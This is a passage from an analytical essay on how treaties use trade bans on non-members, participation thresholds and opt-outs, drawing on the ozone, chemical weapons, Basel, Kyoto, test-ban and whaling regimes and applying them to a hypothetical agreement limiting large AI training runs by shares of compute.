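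In 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the ozone-depleting gas CFC-11 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012 than before, a rise of a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the rise using stations in South Korea and Japan, which catch air blowing off the continent. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than it had between 2008 and 2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which explained 40 to 60% of the global rise. The stations cannot detect emissions from western China or from most of the world, so nobody has located the rest with confidence.

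Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China's government denied that the problem was so large but ordered inspections and prosecuted some producers. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the breach. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes. However, much of the illegal CFC-11 is still in new foam and will escape over the coming decades.

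Members imposed no trade penalty on China. They had been tougher with Russia in 1995, when it announced that it would miss its deadline for ending CFC production. They restricted its exports of the chemicals while donors paid to close the factories, which stopped production in 2000. Russia had admitted the breach and its plants were known. In China the producers were small, hidden and also breaking Chinese law, so sanctions on the state would have been harder to justify. It probably also mattered that China was the largest maker of the substitutes other countries were buying.

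The same uncertainty has arisen again over HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as a by-product. Emissions estimated from air measurements still exceed what countries report. At their November 2026 meeting, members encouraged one another to share data voluntarily but could not agree on terms for hosting new monitoring stations.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to military sites and commercial plants. Many poisons have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into three schedules and limits trade in them according to how useful they are to industry.

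| Schedule | What it covers | Example | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and their closest ingredients, with almost no civilian use | Sarin, mustard gas | Forbidden |
| 2 | Chemicals with some industrial use that could serve as weapons or ingredients | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and of pen ink | Forbidden since April 2000 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, a First World War gas now common in plastics manufacture | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

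The ozone treaty's trade ban covered the goods that non-members most wanted to trade. Under the chemical weapons treaty, those goods are mostly in Schedule 3, which all countries can still trade, so a non-member loses only a small share of its chemical trade.

That small share was still enough to mobilise American companies. The United States signed the convention in 1993, but ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and in September 1996 supporters called off a planned vote because they expected to lose. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, had helped negotiators design the inspections. It warned that if the United States stayed out, its members could lose up to $600 million a year in export sales. On 24 April 1997, five days before the convention took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26.

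The loss would have been about 1% of the industry's exports, then around $60 billion a year. That alone seems unlikely to have won over so many senators. The United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons under a 1985 law, so joining required it to give up very little. If it had ratified late, it would also have missed an initial seat on the OPCW's governing council and places for American inspectors. The industry's support mattered too because it contradicted opponents' claim that inspections would expose trade secrets and burden business.

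The US Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including a rule that inspection samples may not leave the country. The 1998 law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Other members did not exclude the United States over these exemptions. A small state would have found it much harder to remain a member on such terms.

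In 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had never joined. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and North Korea probably keeps a large stockpile. Neither has much reason to give up a weapon or a bargaining position for Schedule 2 imports.

Trade had little to do with Syria joining the Chemical Weapons Convention either. It joined in September 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and with Russia's encouragement, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to ship out and destroy, but the government kept some weapons. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, while Syria was a member. In April 2021 members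 voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights, and in 2023 they recommended that governments stop supplying it with certain chemicals and equipment. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors to look for what he had hidden.

Russia has fared better. It declared the world's largest stockpile, nearly 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in September 2017. Six months later somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed and Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. In 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. In 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine.

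Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, and four years later they voted Russia off the governing council. They have not suspended its vote, partly because the OPCW has not formally blamed Russia for particular attacks, as it did Syria. Russia can also obstruct the process. The convention's strongest remedy is to refer a case to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, which it used in 2017 to end a joint inquiry into the attacks in Syria.

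### The Basel exception

The Basel Convention of 1989, which controls shipments of hazardous waste, followed scandals in which companies from rich countries dumped toxic waste in poor ones. Members may not export hazardous waste to non-members or import it from them, a ban as strict on paper as the ozone treaty's. But Article 11 allows members to make separate agreements with non-members, as long as the waste still gets environmentally sound treatment.

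The United States is the main outsider. It signed the treaty in 1990 and the Senate gave its consent in 1992, but Congress never passed the legislation needed to carry it out. American companies trade waste with other rich countries under an OECD arrangement, and with Canada and Mexico under bilateral agreements from 1986. Because they can still trade with their most important partners, they have had little reason to press Congress as the chemical makers did.

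Haiti is the only other country that signed but never ratified. It has no comparable network of agreements, so the ban applies to it almost in full. Any outsider can in principle use the exception, but in practice it helps the countries that members want to keep trading with.

The disadvantages of staying out have since grown. The Basel rules have covered most mixed plastic waste since 2021 and all electronic waste since 2025, so most developing members cannot legally accept either from the United States. Congress has not acted on joining. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements*, written for the negotiations on a plastics treaty, suggests returning to the Montreal model by completely banning imports of plastics and their ingredients from non-members. The difficulty is that members would also lose from such a ban. They lost little by giving up CFCs from non-members,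 because non-members made so few.

### Did the bans bring states in?

The ozone treaty had a trade ban, but other factors could explain its success. Substitutes arrived quickly and cheaply. Du Pont, the largest CFC maker, at first complained that alternatives were unrealistic, then announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Pfluger points out that consumers neither saw nor cared which coolant their refrigerator used. US government economists estimated that the country would gain far more from its own cuts than they cost, even if it acted alone. Rich producer countries had good reason to join even without the threat of the trade ban in Article 4. DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* calls the treaty's success "remarkably particular" for reasons like these.

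The dates when countries joined provide a rough test. UNEP's list gives the following numbers, leaving out states that inherited membership when a country broke up:

| Year | New members | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | |
| 1989 | 22 | Treaty takes effect |
| 1990 | 13 | Import ban begins; members agree on the Fund |
| 1991 | 8 | Fund opens |
| 1992 | 21 | |
| 1993 | 31 | Export ban begins |
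| 1994 | 14 | |

The second wave peaks around the export ban, as one would expect if small importers feared losing their supply. But the wave began a year after the Fund opened and followed the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, when many governments signed environmental treaties together. Some new members, such as Tuvalu and Kiribati, had hardly any CFC trade to protect and may have joined for a grant or a place at the meetings.

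The first countries to join are better evidence about the role of money. By the London meeting, 23 developing countries that qualified for the ten-year delay had joined, including Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Talks about a fund had begun, but nobody had promised them any money. They joined a treaty that let them use CFCs for ten more years and threatened their trade if they stayed out. China and India were offered the same terms but refused to join until the money came.

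Taiwan is perhaps the clearest case. It can't join UN treaties, so it could not expect money from the Fund or diplomatic prestige from membership. It was also a major exporter of electronics and appliances. Taiwan cut its CFC use on roughly the timetable for rich countries, and its officials said openly that they wanted to avoid trade sanctions. Non-members that kept to the treaty's limits were exempt from the trade ban, which gave Taiwan a reason to comply that it would not have had under a ban on all non-members.

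For large states the best comparison is the United States, which faced a trade ban with few gaps in the chemical weapons treaty and one with a wide gap, Article 11, in the Basel Convention. Its chemical industry lobbied to join the chemical weapons treaty, while its waste industry has managed without Basel membership. Joining Basel would also require Congress to rewrite domestic waste law, whereas the chemical weapons treaty mostly confirmed a decision to disarm that Congress had already made. Even so, the threatened ban on chemical trade gave senators an organised group of exporters in favour of ratification, and Article 11 removed the reason for a similar group to form around Basel.

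## Which states must join before a treaty takes effect

The trade bans in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties could not begin until the treaties took legal effect. A treaty's participation threshold is the number, share or list of states that must ratify it before it takes effect. Governments want a threshold because few will accept a limit while their rivals have none. A trade ban also has little effect if most of the market is outside the treaty.

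The threshold determines what happens when an important state refuses to join. If it is low, the other states can start without that state, but their restraint may achieve little. If the threshold is high, or the treaty requires that state by name, the treaty cannot take effect until the state agrees, which gives it a veto. Suppose a treaty requires ratification by states that together hold a share T of some total, and states holding a share r have already refused. Another state with share s can then block the treaty on its own if s > 1 − r − T.

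### Montreal, chemical weapons and Kyoto

Under *Article 16* of the Montreal Protocol, as published by UNEP, the treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A single state could therefore block it only if it accounted for more than a third of that consumption. China and India used far less, and the protocol took effect without them on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed. Because the shares were fixed at 1986 levels, no country could gain a veto by using more CFCs later. China and India could still bargain for money in 1990, but only because the other members feared their future growth.

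The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, even if the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, had not joined. The sixty-fifth ratification came at the end of October 1996, weeks after American supporters had called off a Senate vote on the treaty. That ratification set the starting date at 29 April 1997.

The Clinton administration could now warn senators that the convention would take effect on a known date whether or not the United States joined, and they approved it just in time. Russia joined in November 1997. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the nuclear test ban talks published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that a flexible rule like this may put more pressure on reluctant states than a rigid one. But the United States had little to lose by joining, so this was an easy test of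 the deadline.

The Kyoto Protocol required 55 ratifications, including developed countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36%, not enough to block the treaty alone. But after President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, the treaty could not take effect if developed countries with more than about 9% of the emissions also refused. Russia had produced 17%, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, so without both countries the rest could reach only 47%.

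Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia knew they had an advantage. EcoEquity's *After Marrakech* (2002) describes how they used the November 2001 talks in Marrakech to weaken the rules on emissions trading and on sinks, the forests and soils that absorb carbon. EcoEquity campaigned for a stronger treaty, so it had reason to stress the damage, but a trade-press report, *Kyoto Negotiators Reach 11th-Hour Accord* (2001), also says that last-minute concessions to Japan and Russia closed the talks. EcoEquity still counted ratification of the weakened treaty as a major victory.

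Russia then waited three more years. Its target was only to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen far below that when Soviet industry collapsed. Yet President Vladimir Putin's economic adviser warned that Kyoto would condemn the country to poverty. Russia was also negotiating with the European Union (EU) over entry to the World Trade Organization, and the warnings probably helped it get better terms. The two sides reached a deal in May 2004, and Russia ratified Kyoto that November. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a study of how the treaty won its ratifications, finds that European countries offered selective incentives to most of the participants. The treaty took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

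A treaty with a share threshold can therefore still take effect after one large state refuses to join, but that refusal can give another large state a veto. Russia had a veto because the United States refused, which had little to do with how much the treaty would cost Russia.

### The test ban and its list of 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, has the most demanding rule of the four treaties for taking effect. All 44 states named in an annex must ratify it first, and after 30 years the treaty is still not in force.

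Most delegations in Geneva had wanted something looser. Sweden proposed 40 ratifications, including those of the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Australia suggested 60 and Japan 30, without naming any states. But Britain, Russia and China insisted on also binding India, Israel and Pakistan, which could make nuclear weapons and had stayed outside the NPT. The British ambassador argued that a simple number would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join. His worry was reasonable, since a test ban would have almost no effect without the states likely to test.

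India had warned for months that it would not sign without a timetable for nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers would never accept. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that countries insisting on India's ratification "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". A draft in May 1996 included a clause meant to bind India, which named the 37 states that would host the main stations of the treaty's monitoring network. India responded by withdrawing its stations, which reduced the network's coverage.

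The final list covers states that belonged to the Geneva conference in June 1996 and had nuclear reactors. Negotiators worded it to exclude Iraq because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain influence by threatening not to ratify. They therefore knew that listing a hostile government would give it leverage, but they still included India and North Korea.

According to UNIDIR, British officials expected the strict rule to reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. But neither country has signed. Pakistan said it would wait until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed.

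Several proposals would have let the treaty start anyway. The United States suggested that if the treaty was not in force after two years, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the conditions, provided that the five nuclear powers were among them. Austria suggested that ratifying states could apply the treaty provisionally. The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, offered the most careful version in June 1996:

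1. If every listed state ratified within five years, the treaty would take effect as planned.
2. If not, but at least 75 states had ratified, it would take effect automatically 180 days later unless one of them asked for a conference.
3. The conference could bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds majority.
4. Any ratifying state that disagreed could postpone its own obligations until the whole list had joined.

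Under the last step, a state worried about a rival could have waited for that rival to join without making everyone else wait. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the plan outright. UNIDIR judges that a similar plan might have succeeded if Ramaker had put it in his first draft, before positions became fixed.

By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, including 35 of the 44 whose ratification is required. The UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty* lists the missing nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even if all the nuclear powers ratified, Egypt alone could keep the treaty from taking effect.

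The treaty has been of some use. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades. The monitoring network already operates, and North Korea is the only country to have tested a bomb this century, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But members have no legal right yet to inspect a suspected test site, which matters more now that governments are accusing one another. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume because of other countries' programmes. His energy secretary denied any such plan, and no test has followed.

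Earlier nuclear treaties had lower thresholds. The 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere needed only the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States to join, and it took effect within three months. France never joined, but it stopped testing in the atmosphere after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice in 1973 and argued that the ban had become a norm for all states. The NPT needed three nuclear powers and 40 other states to join. China and France joined only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect.

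The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* calls the list of 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it takes effect "a fateful strategic error". On balance the record supports this. India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed out of the NPT for more than half a century despite its low threshold, but that threshold let the other states begin without them.

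| Treaty | What it required | Large state that held back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | China, India | Took effect without them |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 states, none named | United States | Senate approved it just before the deadline |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, with 55% of developed countries' 1990 emissions | United States, then Russia | Russia won concessions and ratified; the United States stayed out |
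| Test ban treaty | 44 named states | India, then the United States, China and others | Not in force |

### How large a first group must be

Once a treaty is in force, its members can press others to join, so their combined weight matters as much as their number. Economists have tested this most thoroughly for climate agreements. In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would all charge at least a set minimum price for carbon emissions and would penalize non-members with a flat tariff on all their goods, however clean. *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) reports that in Nordhaus's simulations, a club could attract all 15 of the world's regions if the carbon price was no higher than $25 a ton and the tariff was above 10%. Without a tariff, countries preferred to leave emissions cuts to others.

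Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, built a more detailed model from data on trade, production and emissions. It contains 13 large countries, the EU and five groups of neighbouring countries, each of which acts as one player. The club forms in steps:

1. A core coalition adopts a carbon price, trades freely among its members and puts tariffs on everyone else.
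2. Each outsider compares the cost of adopting the price with the cost of the tariffs, and joins if joining is cheaper. Those that stay out may retaliate with trade taxes of their own.
3. The new members add their tariffs to the penalty, so more outsiders find it worth joining. This repeats until nobody wants to move.
4. The economists raise the carbon price and run the process again, until they find the highest price at which every country joins and the core members are still better off than they are today.

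If the EU and the United States start a club at $53 a ton, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join, because they trade heavily with the core. China joins only after Japan and Mexico have done so, and India and Australia come last. The results depend heavily on who starts:

| Core coalition | Share of world output | Highest price all accept, per ton | Fall in world emissions | Share of the best possible fall |
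|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 26% | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | 46% | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | 64% | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

Emissions would fall by 41%, the best possible result, if every country charged $156 per ton, the estimate Farrokhi and Lashkaripour use for what each ton costs humanity. The EU alone would achieve a third of that reduction, although it produces only an eighth of world emissions. A core can restrict an activity worldwide without accounting for most of it, provided that others depend on its markets.

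China has a smaller economy than the United States but raises the price by twice as much. Its tariffs would add to the pressure on reluctant countries such as India and Indonesia, which are close to indifferent about joining. But part of the gain may come from the rules of the game. An outsider joins only if membership is better than staying out, whereas a core member is in the club from the start and only has to end up better off than it is today. The $89 therefore measures the value of China's early commitment without showing how to obtain it.

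Tariffs reduce emissions far less without a club. If each country sets the carbon tax that suits it best and also taxes the carbon in its imports, the import taxes lower world emissions by only 1.3% beyond what the domestic taxes achieve, or 3.4% of the further cut that full cooperation would bring. The import taxes miss all the emissions from goods and services that never cross a border. They also charge every company at its industry's national average, so a company that cleans up its own factory pays no less. And as the taxes reduce demand for fuel, its price falls and countries with weak climate policies burn more.

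### What the simulations assume about a large outsider

In these simulations, every government knows what it would gain and lose by joining, and none misjudges the danger or another country's patience. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour infer how much each government cares about climate damage from its existing environmental taxes, and estimate about $53 a ton for the EU and just under $7 for the United States. Governments know much less about the effects of limiting AI, and a state that expects a decisive advantage from staying ahead may see little reason to respond to a tariff.

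Penalties are also certain in the model because members gain from imposing them. Members choose the tariffs that transfer the most from outsiders to themselves, typically around 17%. To keep the calculations manageable, the economists also assume that leaving the club damages a country's reputation, although they check that the final club would hold without this assumption. Real members may hesitate to punish a state that sells them things they need, as the ozone treaty's members probably did with China over CFC-11.

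Outsiders in the model can retaliate only by taxing trade with members. They cannot cut off the supply of a vital mineral, threaten an ally or pay other countries to stay out, as a great power might. They also retaliate separately. Bourany finds that if outsiders coordinate their tariffs, members have more reason to leave when the carbon price is high and the club's own tariffs are moderate. A large enough club can still win by threatening to escalate the trade war.

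Bourany also disagrees about who would join. In his model, the best club for the world leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, charges $110 a ton and puts a 50% tariff on outsiders. The excluded countries export oil and gas and trade relatively little else, so they would join only if the carbon price were very low. Yet in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, Russia and Saudi Arabia join at $53, probably because Bourany's main version lets members buy fuel from outsiders free of tariffs. When the tariff also covers oil and gas, every country joins. The penalty has to cover what the outsider sells, which is also why the chemical weapons treaty's narrow trade ban did so little to persuade North Korea.

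Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model requires every country to join, so the carbon price can be no higher than the most reluctant country will accept. Bourany's model accepts that a few will stay out in return for a higher price among the rest. Treaty negotiators make the same choice between wider membership and stricter terms when they set a participation threshold.

### A threshold in shares of compute

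An agreement limiting large AI training runs could borrow its threshold from the ozone treaty. It might take effect once 15 states have ratified it, if together they held at least two-thirds of the world's estimated AI compute on a fixed date. In a hypothetical case, state A holds 50% of the compute, B 20%, C 12% and D 8%, and many small states share the remaining 10%.

| Share of compute required | States that could block it alone | States that could block it alone after A refuses |
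|---|---|---|
| 90% | A, B, C | Already blocked |
| Two-thirds | A | Already blocked |
| 45% | None | B, C, D |
| 30% | None | None |

A two-thirds threshold worked for ozone because neither of the large holdouts had close to a third of world consumption. Where one state has more than a third of an activity, the same threshold gives it a veto, much as if the treaty had named it as a required party. At 45%, the agreement could take effect without A, but B, C and D could then each block it, as Russia could with Kyoto, and demand concessions for ratifying. At 30%, no single state could block it, even after A refused. But if both A and B stayed out, it would cover less than a third of the world's compute.

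Negotiators would also have to decide which state a data centre's compute counts toward. If a company from A owns a data centre in a small state, the chips count toward A's share if compute is assigned by ownership and toward the small state's share if it is assigned by location. Counting by location could give a small state a veto if it attracted enough foreign data centres. Measuring shares on a fixed date would prevent states from buying chips later to gain influence, but shares can change quickly, and a state with little compute on that date might have a large amount outside the treaty by the time it took effect.

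No share of the total is enough if one training run anywhere could cause a catastrophe. But requiring every state capable of such a run to join would repeat the test ban's mistake of letting any one of them block the treaty. Ramaker's plan is a better model. The agreement could take effect once states with a modest share of the total had joined, and any member could suspend its own limits until a named rival joined. Two rivals might then wait for each other indefinitely, but the other members could begin reporting and inspections in the meantime.

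## Legal ways out: objections and withdrawal in the whaling regime

Ramaker's plan for the test ban would have let a ratifying state suspend its obligations until a rival joined. The whaling treaty has made it easier for members to avoid obligations since 1946. A member can exempt itself from a new rule by sending a letter, and if that is not enough, it can leave the treaty.

Fifteen governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington in 1946. They wanted to protect whales so that they could keep hunting them. The convention's text, as published by the Centre for International Law, lists "the orderly development of the whaling industry" as a purpose, and whaling states have cited that phrase ever since against members that want a permanent ban.

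### How members make rules and escape them

The working rules, such as which species ships may hunt and how many, are in a Schedule attached to the convention. The members, who meet as the International Whaling Commission (IWC), have one vote each and can amend the Schedule by three-quarters of the votes cast. Article V(3), as the International Whaling Commission's *The Convention* gives it, then sets this timetable:

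1. The commission notifies every government of the amendment, which binds them all after 90 days unless one of them objects.
2. If one does, the amendment binds nobody for another 90 days, and other members may use the delay to object too.
3. After that it binds every member except the objectors, who stay exempt until they withdraw their objections.

The second step keeps members from being bound by a rule that doesn't bind a competitor, but it also means one objection can lead to others. France and Australia, which now oppose whaling, used the procedure early on. France objected to an amendment in 1949 and Australia to a rule on sperm whales in 1951.

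Governments have other legal ways out. Under Article VIII, a government may issue its own nationals permits to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever number it thinks fit. The article also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so they can sell the meat. Article XI lets a member leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. A state that joins or rejoins can attach a reservation rejecting a particular rule, although other members may dispute the reservation.

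Withdrawal was a serious threat in the early decades, when a handful of countries did most of the whaling. Norway and the Netherlands left in 1959 in a dispute over how to divide the Antarctic catch, and the commission suspended its Antarctic limit for two seasons. Whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year around that time and about 2.9 million over the twentieth century, according to Statista.

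### Pirate whalers and their one customer

Members tightened their limits in the 1970s, and some of the hunting moved to countries outside the commission. Chile, Peru, South Korea and Spain ran whaling industries as non-members. Other whalers used flags of convenience, registering their ships in countries with little oversight.

The best-known of these ships, the *Sierra*, hunted in the Atlantic for most of the 1970s. A Liechtenstein company owned it, a Norwegian commanded it, and it flew the flag of Somalia and later of Cyprus, neither of them an IWC member. The crew kept the best meat and dumped much of the rest of each whale overboard.

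Pressing the flag states would have achieved little, because the *Sierra*'s owner could have found another flag within weeks. But nearly all the meat went to Japan, a commission member. The commission asked members to stop buying whale products from non-members, and Japan banned such imports in 1979. The activist Paul Watson rammed the *Sierra* off Portugal that July, and saboteurs sank it in Lisbon harbour the following February.

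The United States was meanwhile pressing the non-member governments, using the first of two laws:

- The Pelly Amendment of 1971 lets the Commerce Secretary certify that a country's fishing or whaling undermines an international conservation programme. The president may then ban imports of that country's fish, or since 1992 of any of its products, but does not have to.
- The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 removed the president's choice. A certified country automatically lost at least half of its fishing quota in American waters.

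In December 1978 the Commerce Secretary certified Chile, Peru and South Korea. All three had joined the IWC by the end of 1979, as had Spain, and the United States imposed no sanctions on any of them. Japan's import ban came in the same months, so it is hard to say which pressure mattered more. Both were easy to apply because these countries had small whaling industries, exported fish to the United States, and sold most of their whale meat to Japan. The ozone treaty's bans on trade with non-members worked on small importers in much the same way, by closing off a market they could not replace.

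### Norway, which kept its objection

In July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. In paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, which contains this moratorium, the commission also promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and consider other limits. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru withdrew its objection the next year.

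Norway still has its objection but did not use it for five seasons. The International Whaling Commission's catch table shows 373 minke whales for 1987, then only small research catches until 1993. The pause began with American pressure. The US Commerce Secretary certified Norway in June 1986, and within weeks the Norwegian government announced that it would stop commercial whaling after the 1987 season.

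By the early 1990s the commission's scientists had worked out a method for setting cautious quotas, but the members still would not set any. Norway resumed hunting in 1993 and set itself a quota of 296 whales, according to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*. The United States certified Norway again, but President Bill Clinton declined to ban imports of its fish. Norway's catch reached 736 in 2014. Around that time Sandra Altherr of the campaign group Pro Wildlife complained to The Local that "we don't see any diplomatic measures on Norway".

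### Japan, which gave its objection up

Japan's objection at first worked as Article V provides. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1985) set catch limits at zero, except for sperm whales in the western North Pacific, because Japan had objected to an earlier limit there. Japan took 200 of these whales in 1986.

But Japanese boats also caught a lot of fish off Alaska, worth far more than the whales, and Packwood-Magnuson put that fishery at risk. In November 1984 the two governments made a deal. Japan would withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States would not certify Japan in the meantime. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required certification, and lost five to four in the Supreme Court in 1986.

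Japan kept its promise and in the same year began whaling under Article VIII, which allows research permits. Its ships returned to the Antarctic in the 1987/88 season and killed 273 minke whales. By 2005 Japan was taking 1,243 whales a year under these permits in the Antarctic and North Pacific, and selling the meat.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, over Japan's Antarctic whaling programme. The court ruled against Japan in March 2014 by 12 votes to 4. It accepted that the programme broadly involved scientific research, but found that Japan had not shown the design to be reasonable for the programme's stated aims. Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, along with 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. It had killed far fewer, and no humpbacks, but had not changed its research plan to match.

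Japan obeyed the judgment and took no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. It returned the next year with a new programme and a lower target, and killed between 333 and 335 minke whales in each of four seasons. In October 2015 it also lawfully changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction, so that no state could use that acceptance to bring another case about marine living resources.

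In September 2018 the commission rejected, by 41 votes to 27, a Japanese plan to allow some commercial whaling again. On 26 December, six days before the annual deadline, Japan gave notice that it would leave. It resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019, but only in its own waters. Only members had the right to issue research permits, so Japan lost its legal basis for hunting in the Antarctic when it left. Its catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to about 300 a year.

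### Iceland, which left and came back

Iceland's parliament decided by a single vote not to object to the moratorium, and the country hunted whales under research permits until 1989. When the United States considered sanctions in 1987, Icelandic ministers hinted that these might affect the NATO air base at Keflavik, and the United States did not impose them. A Greenpeace boycott of Icelandic fish seems to have had more effect than the threat of sanctions. Exporters lost contracts in the United States and West Germany, and the research whaling stopped.

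Iceland left the commission in 1992 and asked in 2001 to return with a reservation against the moratorium. Members refused that year, and again in 2002 by 25 votes to 20, as Just Food reported. They were right to worry about the precedent, because a state that can leave and come back without a rule it dislikes can get around the 90-day limit on objections. But at a special meeting in October 2002, members readmitted Iceland by 19 votes to 18.

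With its reservation, recorded in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while members were making progress on a new management scheme. Sweden formally objected to the reservation within weeks. Talks on the scheme stalled, and Iceland's commercial hunt began in October 2006.

The table below adds up commercial and research catches from the commission's figures. It counts each Antarctic season in the year it began.

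| | 1986 | 1988 | 2005 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 3,028 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 2,769 | 241 | 1,243 | 640 | 270 |
| Norway | 379 | 29 | 639 | 454 | 581 |
| Iceland | 116 | 78 | 39 | 152 | 148 |
| Total | 6,292 | 348 | 1,921 | 1,246 | 999 |

The four states' catch fell by 94% between 1986 and 1988. By 2005 it had risen back to almost a third of its 1986 level. Three of the states were still whaling, Norway under its objection and Japan and Iceland under research permits.

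### Why American pressure moved Japan only in part

The American laws led Japan to drop its objection, but it kept whaling. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argues in *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000) that such American threats work when the target depends on the American market and believes the United States will carry them out. It helps if an American industry would gain from the sanction, since environmentalists then have an ally.

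All of these conditions held for Japan in 1984. American fishermen wanted foreign boats out of their waters, so they would have welcomed a cut in Japan's fishing quota. The threat was also credible. The United States certified the Soviet Union in 1985 and halved its fishing quota, and Soviet commercial whaling ended two years later.

But the threat could only work while there were quotas to cut. American boats were taking over the fishing grounds, and by 1988 Japan had almost no allocation left. When the Commerce Secretary certified Japan that year over its research whaling, President Ronald Reagan barred it from fishing in American waters, which by then had little effect. Reagan could still have banned imports under Pelly, but that would have hurt American seafood buyers and angered a close ally, and no industry lobby pushed hard enough to outweigh them. Clinton also chose not to ban imports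 in 2000, after Japan had started killing sperm and Bryde's whales under permits in the North Pacific.

The United States has never imposed a Pelly import ban on a whaling country. Its only such ban, in 1994, was against Taiwan over its trade in tiger and rhinoceros parts. Taiwan was a much easier target than Japan or Norway, and it gave way within a year.

The 1984 deal was also too narrow, because it required Japan to give up one legal way out but left another open under Article VIII.

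### Are lawful exits worth having?

Anti-whaling groups see these exits as the moratorium's main flaw. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales from 1986 to August 2024, all under provisions of the convention or from outside it, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024). Most countries with a whaling industry found a way around the moratorium, while countries that did not want to hunt whales accepted it in full.

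The legal scholar David Caron took nearly the opposite view in a 1995 article on the commission. He argued that states had agreed to let a majority make rules only because each could refuse to be bound. If a powerful member punishes a state for using that right, in his view, the majority no longer has to persuade anyone, and the minority starts to look for another forum. His example was the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission, which Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands founded in 1992 as an alternative.

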